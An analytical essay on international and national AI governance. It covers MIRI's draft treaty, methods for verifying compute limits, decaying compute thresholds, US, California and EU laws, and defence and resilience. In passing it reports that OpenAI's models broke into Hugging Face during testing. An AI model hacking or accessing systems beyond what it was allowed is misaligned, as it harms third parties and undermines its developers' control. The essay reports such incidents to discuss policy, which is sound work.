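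A serious weakness of this structure is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Members that suspected a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the council approved the inspection by consensus. Baruch refused to let any country veto punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected his plan. By allowing a veto, MIRI's draft gives both powers more reason to sign but leaves them relying on their spies to check on each other. Blocking an inspection would at least suggest that a country had something to hide, and the other could respond by leaving the agreement.

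### Force against a country that refuses

The draft treaty lets members sabotage, seize or bomb any country's hardware if they have credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. They should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. A country that attacks must publicly explain its target and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

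In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that it is safer for the great powers to say plainly that they would use force to stop superintelligence than to leave this vague. Wars have started because a leader misread a warning. Yudkowsky notes one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British diplomacy for weakness. Yudkowsky thinks that if the great powers make clear that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using force, nobody will test them and they will not have to attack.

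This works only if the country making the threat is right about its target. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A datacentre is even easier to misjudge from outside, since the same building could be training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Bombing can also end the access inspectors need, as it did in Iran.

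The legal basis is doubtful as well. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend that right to imminent attacks, but building a computer system is far from either. A country outside the treaty would not have promised to accept the strike peacefully, and it might have nuclear weapons.

The treaty's threat of force could also do little to restrain the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips, because neither could bomb the other's datacentres without risking nuclear war. Their compliance would depend on both governments believing that superintelligence would kill their populations. If either stopped believing this, the threat would probably not restrain it.

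### What inspectors can and cannot check

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking compliance with an agreement into three jobs: ensuring that monitored chips do only what the rules allow, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Some methods are much closer to ready than others. Most of the ratings in the table are Ansari's, and the satellite row draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

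| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Ready | They leave out private datacentres |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether chips are training a model | Ready where the owner co-operates | It may fail if the owner disguises the work |
| Electricity monitoring | Large, steady loads | Ready for rough checks | Other heavy computing looks similar |
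| Satellite images | Large datacentres | Ready above about 10 megawatts | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large rental | Near-term | A customer can split work among suppliers |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | Nobody has shown a working prototype |

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers measured this when nobody was trying to fool it. Existing Nvidia chips count their own operations, but their engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by a government. Ansari argues that it may be enough for treaty hardware to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, even if it can't always prevent it.

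At known sites, inspectors can fall back on watching the chips in person and, if they still have doubts, having the power switched off. Tracking new chips is also feasible while so few factories make them. Both jobs would be expensive, but neither requires a scientific breakthrough.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. A datacentre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. A datacentre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test, one program for spotting datacentres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

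Paper records help track AI chips, but they leave gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips or even 100,000, although the larger site would be hard to hide.

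### Why computation thresholds decay

Governments would prefer to regulate AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so the number of operations used in training serves as a substitute. Belfield reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, ten thousand times as many as its GPT-2. European law imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for an outright ban, including one that sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and two that set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

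Any fixed threshold protects less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year, across models released between 2012 and 2023. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual rate.

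At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need a third as many after one year and a twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the number after three years could be between about 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵. Progress can also come in jumps. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

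Belfield expects governments to raise their thresholds over time, so that the rules cover only the few largest projects and leave smaller companies alone. But to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, governments would have to lower the threshold every year, because the ability takes less and less computing power to develop. A regulator who raised the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to keep up with the frontier would exempt abilities that had been worth regulating a few years earlier, just as more people could afford them.

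### How long could a few countries do the job?

If a dangerous ability first takes 10²⁷ operations, a developer would need 100,000 H100s for about four months, under MIRI's assumptions about how efficiently chips work. The table shows how quickly a four-month project would shrink if efficiency improved threefold a year.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed | How easy the site would be to find |
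|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 100,000 | Very hard to hide |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 | Satellites would probably find it |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 | It could pass for an ordinary commercial building |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 140 | It would fill little more than a shipping container |

After a little over two years, the project would be too small for satellites to detect. It would need even fewer chips if chips improved or the developer was willing to wait more than four months.

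Tamper-resistant counters would probably arrive too late to help with this example. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years for enough new chips to come into use. By then, the same ability would take between 15 and 240 H100s. The lower figure is just below the number that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep without supervision.

Governments could gain time by tracking every new chip from the factory. A secret project could then use only chips that had gone missing before tracking began, so starting early matters a great deal. Restricting research could also gain time by slowing improvements in efficiency, though such restrictions are harder to enforce than limits on hardware. Rival chipmakers seem a less urgent threat, judging by Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei.

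On these figures, the United States and China could probably keep a new ability from everyone else for two to four years after it first became possible, if they trusted each other enough to act together and nobody published or stole the model. Acting alone, the United States could slow other countries but is unlikely to stop China. Export controls also do nothing about the risk from American companies.

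After that, the number of countries involved starts to matter more than their power. Two governments with satellites and control over chip exports can deal with a project that needs 100,000 chips, wherever it is, but they cannot search every building in the world for one that needs 140. The local police, tax office and electricity company might find it, but only if their government wanted them to look. As the computing requirement falls, frontier AI becomes more like a pathogen, and a rule that a few powerful countries could once have enforced comes to depend on the cooperation of the least willing government.

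## What do existing AI laws and agreements do for people outside their borders?

As of December 2026, the only AI rules that a court could enforce against a company come from towns, states, countries and the European Union. Governments' declarations and talks cover far more of the world but have no legal force. Apart from Nigeria's own laws, a resident of Lagos has to rely on promises and on rules written for Californians or Europeans that happen to protect people elsewhere.

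| Rule or agreement | Whom it binds | What it does for people abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Local datacentre bans | Builders in one town or county | Almost nothing, since developers can build elsewhere |
| Proposed US datacentre moratorium | Nobody unless Congress passes it | It would deny American chips to countries without similar laws |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers, most of which are based there | It makes them publish safety plans that anyone can read |
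| US voluntary safety pact | Nobody | American companies promise to stop their models from hacking |
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based | It requires safety tests on models that people elsewhere also use |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody until enough signatories ratify it | Little, even if it takes effect |
| US–China talks | Nobody | They might lead to limits on the two main builders |
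| Paris Call | Nobody | Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | They offer scientific advice and a seat for every country |

### Datacentre bans

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures, and in 40 they chose to limit datacentres (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). By then, more than 300 local moratoriums were in force across 45 states, most commonly for a year (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). A law that President Trump signed on 3 December speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but datacentres rarely need them, so towns and states keep most of their power over datacentres.

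Most of the voters' reasons were local too. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes anger about electricity bills and tax breaks, including a Texas exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses.

Many of the local bans apply only to sites that would draw more than 25 megawatts. A datacentre just under that limit could hold about 25,000 H100 chips. In four months, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times the training threshold at which European law imposes extra duties on a model's developer. The limit makes sense for protecting a town's power supply, but it would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model in the town or in the next county.

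Developers can also build across a national border. Singapore stopped approving new datacentres in 2019, largely because of the electricity they use, and began allowing them again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, which became one of South-East Asia's largest datacentre markets. The pause saved electricity in Singapore, but the move to Johor did nothing for people worried about what the datacentres compute. For this reason, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and West, 2026) argues that pauses can't replace oversight of the companies themselves.

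### A national pause with a chip embargo

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Congress in March, and a House version followed in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI datacentres in the country until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers, protected communities near datacentres, and expressly lifted the moratorium.

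The bill would also bar exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents this as a way to stop a global race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Because it would affect other countries, the export rule partly addresses Yudkowsky's objection to a purely national ban.

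To keep buying chips, however, a country would need laws comparable to the whole American package. Strict safety approval would not be enough if the country subsidised datacentres or gave nearby residents no power to reject them. The bill doesn't define "comparable", so the Commerce Department would have to decide how closely the laws must match. The export ban would also start as soon as the bill became law, before the United States had passed the laws it was asking others to match, so at first it would apply to almost every country. A government that feared only catastrophe would have a much better reason to join a club that required only safety rules.

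People abroad would also remain exposed to risks from existing datacentres. The bill would stop construction and upgrades, but it wouldn't limit what companies do with the chips they already have, including training models. A less noticed clause might help other countries more directly. It would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI datacentre's energy use and allow it to inspect the sites, which would give any future treaty inspectors a list of sites to start from.

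The bill has little support so far. Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with a member of Trump's cabinet that it would be waving a "surrender flag" to China. The bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying they would be willing to slow down if other countries did. Under the bill, the United States would go first and use chips to persuade other countries to follow, which would work least well on China.

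### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

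California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The victims don't have to live in California, so a developer's plan has to cover harm to people in other countries too.

SB 53 mainly requires companies to write, publish and follow a plan. It doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away stronger safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Incident reports go to Californian officials, who may pass them to the federal government but don't have to warn other countries, whereas the 1986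 convention requires governments to do so after a nuclear accident.

California can still do more for outsiders than almost any other state, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. It is more like Iceland in Yudkowsky's example than like the city that banned datacentres. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California is carrying out SB 53, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance around the world.

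After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company with users in many countries, California's attorney general opened an investigation. He announced a subpoena for evidence in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If a court made OpenAI test its models more safely, people everywhere would benefit. But the attorney general answers to Californian voters, and a foreign victim could not have made him bring the case.

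New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed an AI law. All three laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Legal threats can change a law even if they never succeed in court. By July, Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker one while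 facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, though no court had ruled on them.

Only Congress can clearly pre-empt, or override, state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and would create federal duties instead. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

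### A promise at the White House

The US government mostly trusts AI companies to police themselves. At the end of September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump, who called it "morally binding". They agreed to keep strong internal controls, work with outside auditors, and make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The pact appears to have no penalties and to let companies choose their own auditors and keep the findings secret, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also announced an oversight board without saying who would sit on it.

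The promise not to hack covers American and foreign victims alike, so on paper it protects more people than most laws do. It might also gain some legal force indirectly, because consumer-protection law lets governments sue companies that mislead the public, and a company that broke a public safety promise could face such a case. If an American model attacks a foreign company's computers, that company cannot enforce the pact until someone wins a case like this.

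### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, is the strongest law that reaches foreign AI companies. An American or Chinese company must comply if it sells a model in the EU, or if people there use what its system produces. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it applies directly to companies without further national law (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*).

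Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they built them. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, much more than California's law allows.

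The EU's AI Act protects Europeans first. It defines systemic risk by a model's effects on the EU market, and it exempts military uses and research on models that are not yet on sale. A company that kept its most powerful model for its own use might have no obligations to the Commission, although the model could still escape the company's control or help an attacker. If the company later sold the model in Europe, the required tests would probably come too late to prevent an accident during training.

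### Treaties and declarations

The Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. By March 2026 the EU and 18 countries had signed it, including Britain, Canada and Japan, but Golpayegani and colleagues found that none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to take effect. It would then be the first binding international treaty on AI, though it would mainly cover governments' own use of the technology. Countries that joined could choose how to deal with private companies and could exempt national security. The convention was not meant to stop a company in one country from endangering people in another.

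Other agreements cover more countries but are not legally binding. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be the most useful part for outsiders. If OpenAI warned the other signatories about a new kind of attack, their security agencies could prepare for it, and the warning would probably spread beyond the sixteen signatories.

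### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, have publicly promised less than the Paris signatories. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to Axios. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China called for keeping AI "always under human control" in its account of the meeting. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

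Only the two governments that share a warning channel receive its warnings. Limits agreed between the United States and China would do more for a resident of Lagos than declarations by countries without frontier developers, but so far the two governments have only agreed to talk.

### The United Nations

The UN, by contrast, has near-universal membership but little power to compel its members. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, despite American objections. The panel assesses evidence but does not make rules. Governments, companies and scientists met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall valued the meeting because every country had a seat. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they call national regulation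 "necessary but insufficient", arguing that most countries lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules that they had no part in writing.

In September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face break-in. The same month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, also reports that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework, with independent oversight, within a year. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it, and at least one of the two most important governments is opposed.

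### Do strict rules spread?

A law can protect people outside its territory if companies decide to follow it everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to ignore. German companies that had already built cleaner cars for California then supported stricter limits in Europe, where some of their rivals had not built such cars.

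In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect". She argues that EU rules become global when five conditions hold: the market is large, the regulators are capable, the rules are strict, the people they protect cannot easily move, and the product is expensive to make in several versions. For example, once EU law required phones to have a USB-C port, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide instead of making a separate European model.

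Companies often limit a law's protections to the customers it covers when they can cheaply separate them from the rest. Shortly before Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American ones, which put them beyond the new law. Europe's stronger law thus led Facebook to remove a legal protection that Nigerian users already had. Microsoft, by contrast, extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere.

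Training an AI model is so expensive that a company will usually make one for the whole world. If, before selling that model in Paris, the company tests whether it can help people make biological weapons, the test also covers the model sold in Lagos. But the company can easily vary filters, features and terms of service by country. European law is therefore likely to spread safety testing further than it spreads protection against misuse. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, 2022) similarly predicted that only some parts of the EU's AI Act would change companies' behaviour abroad.

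Governments also copy each other. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to foreign systems that affect the Korean market and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Before New York's frontier AI law took effect, the state rewrote it to follow California's more closely. The June draft in Congress appeared nine months after California passed SB 53, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws. So far, the rules that have spread are mostly duties to publish and report, which companies resist least. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to.

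### When companies withhold a product instead

A company can also withhold a product from places whose rules it dislikes. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could interpret images from users in the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, and Apple delayed its main AI features in the EU because of a competition law. People in other countries could still download Meta's model, and anyone who wanted to misuse it against Europeans could do so from outside the EU.

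A government's power over AI companies also depends on what it demands in return for access to its market. Suppose a company makes $2 billion a year in profit from sales in Europe. It would spend $50 million on safety tests to keep selling there. But if the EU told it not to build its next model anywhere, and that model was worth $20 billion in profit elsewhere, the company would leave. A government can therefore use access to its market to get testing, documentation and warnings much more easily than restraint, which Yudkowsky thinks people need. Europe would have to act with other large markets, or with the countries that supply the chips, to demand restraint.

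It is harder for an AI developer to move out of a jurisdiction than to withhold a product from it. When California considered a stronger bill than SB 53 in 2024, OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But the bill applied to companies that did business in California, so moving their offices elsewhere would not have been enough to escape it. The governor vetoed the bill, and the frontier companies have stayed in California under SB 53, though that is only weak evidence that they would stay under a strict law.

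### Are local laws worth having?

Yudkowsky's objection is almost entirely right about a town that bans datacentres, because the company can build the same system elsewhere. It is much weaker against California or the EU, which can compel a company to test, report or pay wherever its computers are. That power matters a lot for the AI harms that have already happened, such as break-ins during tests. One state could have prevented several of the 2026 incidents, including those with foreign victims, by forcing the companies based there to keep test models off the internet.

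Against a superintelligence, these laws mostly provide information. Developers publish safety plans describing what they intend to do, and incident reports could alert governments to a growing danger. People abroad can read the plans, but they depend on Californian or European officials to share the incident reports. Reports alone don't stop a dangerous system, and if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure would kill everyone, rules triggered by an incident would come too late.

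Local laws can still make treaties easier to reach. States carry out treaties through their own legislation, and a government that cannot inspect its own developers would have nothing to offer a treaty partner. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. By the time of the negotiations, it had shown that substitutes worked, and its companies had reason to want the same limits on foreign rivals. Aguirre, who wants to halt the most dangerous AI research, also starts with national measures. He asks every country to license developers, make them liable for harm and bar unsafe companies from its market.

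Weak laws may reduce the pressure for stronger ones, since legislators can point to a law that has passed. California's SB 53 gives some support to this worry, because it is weaker than the bill that failed a year earlier. But SB 53 did pass, two more states followed, and Congress is now considering emergency powers that none of the state laws includes. Supporters of a treaty have little reason to oppose such laws, as long as people don't assume the laws do what a treaty would.

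*Global Minds, Local Governance*, an essay in the University of Illinois Law Review's online edition, proposes that countries agree on binding core rules for shared concerns such as safety and leave local uses, such as AI in policing or healthcare, to national law. Each country could then fit its rules for a hospital's chatbot to its own legal system. This division is harder to apply when the model behind the chatbot can also help an attacker abroad.

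### Does crossing borders justify overriding the states?

Opponents of state AI laws and supporters of a treaty both start from the fact that AI crosses borders. In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

Supporters of local laws tend to overlook that a state's rules can burden outsiders, just as its dangers can. If California banned a model that helped doctors, patients in Ohio, who have no vote in California, might lose it too. A legislature that ignores outsiders can therefore regulate too strictly as well as too loosely. The burden depends on the law. A requirement to publish a safety plan would hardly affect patients in Ohio, but a ban on a medical model could seriously harm them.

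American courts don't automatically strike down a state law because it affects people outside the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule that pork sold in the state must come from pigs whose mothers had enough room to turn around, although nearly all of that pork came from farms elsewhere. Congress can still end a state's influence beyond its borders. California's vehicle rules were the original example of the California effect, but in 2025 Congress revoked the federal permissions for several of them, including the planned phase-out of new petrol cars.

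AI's effects cross state lines, which is a good reason to set a federal minimum standard. But canceling state rules before that standard exists would leave people in every state, and abroad, with less protection. The executive order of December 2025 directed the government to challenge state laws immediately, while any national standard had to wait for Congress.

Pre-emption is easier to justify under the FRONTIER Act because federal rules would take the place of the state laws it displaced. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. No state's transparency law grants a comparable power, so a resident of Lagos could be safer under the Act even if it replaced SB 53. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, opposed the June draft but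 thought that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Trahan's proposal to let states pass stricter laws would fit that advice. Barring all stricter state laws would need a further argument, for example that companies could not obey two sets of rules at once.

If AI needs a single federal standard because it crosses state lines, it should also need an international one because it crosses national borders. Trump is the main advocate of a federal standard, but he told the UN that he would accept no international scheme. He could defend both positions by arguing that Americans can vote out a president but not a world regulator. That is a serious argument, but it concerns accountability rather than AI's reach, and Californians could use it to defend their own legislature against Washington.

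## Could defences or safer designs make global rules unnecessary?

A country that cannot control what foreigners build can still try to protect its own people from it. Good enough defences would make a careless laboratory or AI company abroad much less dangerous, without requiring its government's agreement. Engineers could also redesign a technology so that it no longer harms people far away. Either approach, if it worked well enough, could protect distant bystanders without shared rules.

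### Stopping an outbreak instead of a laboratory

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose a new virus would normally pass from each person to three others. If cleaner indoor air prevented half of those infections and masks prevented 40 per cent of the rest, each person would infect 0.9 others and the outbreak would die out. The outbreak would keep growing with only one of these measures, but using them doesn't require knowing who made the virus.

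Early detection gives people time to act. If infections double every three days, finding a virus when one person in 100,000 has it, instead of one in 1,000, gains about 20 days. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and officials offered children booster vaccinations although doctors had found no paralysed patients. Those scientists were looking for a known virus. To find an engineered one, a laboratory may have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs much more. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) of "stealth" pandemics that spread widely before anyone falls ill. HIV had spread for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

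Protective equipment is cheap compared with a pandemic. A reusable rubber respirator costs roughly $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Getting people to wear masks is difficult. In a trial covering some 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections fell by only about 9 per cent. People might wear better masks more consistently against a deadlier disease, but no trial has tested that.

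Germicidal light can protect people without their co-operation. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, 13 per cent of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found less benefit, probably because children also infected each other elsewhere. Newer lamps use far-UVC, a wavelength that barely penetrates skin or eyes, so they can shine on people directly. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that five such lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98 per cent in a room-sized chamber. Evidence from occupied buildings is much weaker. A trial of germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found only a small reduction in respiratory infections, which could have been due to chance.

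Vaccines have the best record of these defences. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacture took most of 2020. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, now wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That could still be too late, because if infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infection could become 8.6 billion in that time. Masks and clean air would have to slow the spread until the vaccine arrived.

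Poorer countries would also need access to these defences. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten had in the poorest. If defences replaced rules on laboratories, a resident of Lagos would depend on foreign manufacturers instead of foreign regulators, and governments would still need to agree on how to share the supplies.

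### The case for resilience to AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend a similar approach to AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, governments can't rely on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, and making one company's models safe won't protect anyone from other companies' models. They want a broad range of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. But they also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which could delay these defences.

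*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. A hospital worried about hackers, for example, might keep some equipment off the internet, repair its software promptly and practise working from backups.

Governments have a selfish reason to pay for much of this, because their own countries get most of the benefit. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem and that paying for them will reduce what a country gains from AI. Private money is arriving too, including $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has committed to resilience (Woollaston 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). But even in the United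 States, operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) in *Load-Bearing*.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more political case for defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people should deliberately choose which technologies to develop, since pursuing profit won't lead to the right ones. In *d/acc* (2025), he favours tools more useful for protecting than for destroying, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that anyone can check. Where attacking is easy, he expects either constant danger or a ruler who gains permanent power by offering protection. He wants tools that keep people safe whether or not those in charge are good.

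Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of decentralised defence, but he doesn't think defence is enough. At least if the danger is close, he would support making industrial AI chips stop working unless major international bodies approved them all every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two while people strengthened their defences. He calls this a stopgap, because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

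### The repair of PHP

An emergency in October 2026 tested whether defenders could keep up with AI. It involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, found a way to exploit them that let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without a password.

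Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. The maintainers then spent months preparing repairs and getting them to the largest web hosts in secret. They released the repairs to everyone on 21 October, sooner than planned, because identifiers for the flaws had leaked, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before that release. Someone else therefore already knew how to use the flaws.

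There are conflicting accounts of the damage. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the attack as ravaging servers, but Whittaker found that the mass break-ins he had expected did not happen. He credits the secrecy and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker's account seems more likely, since Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted.

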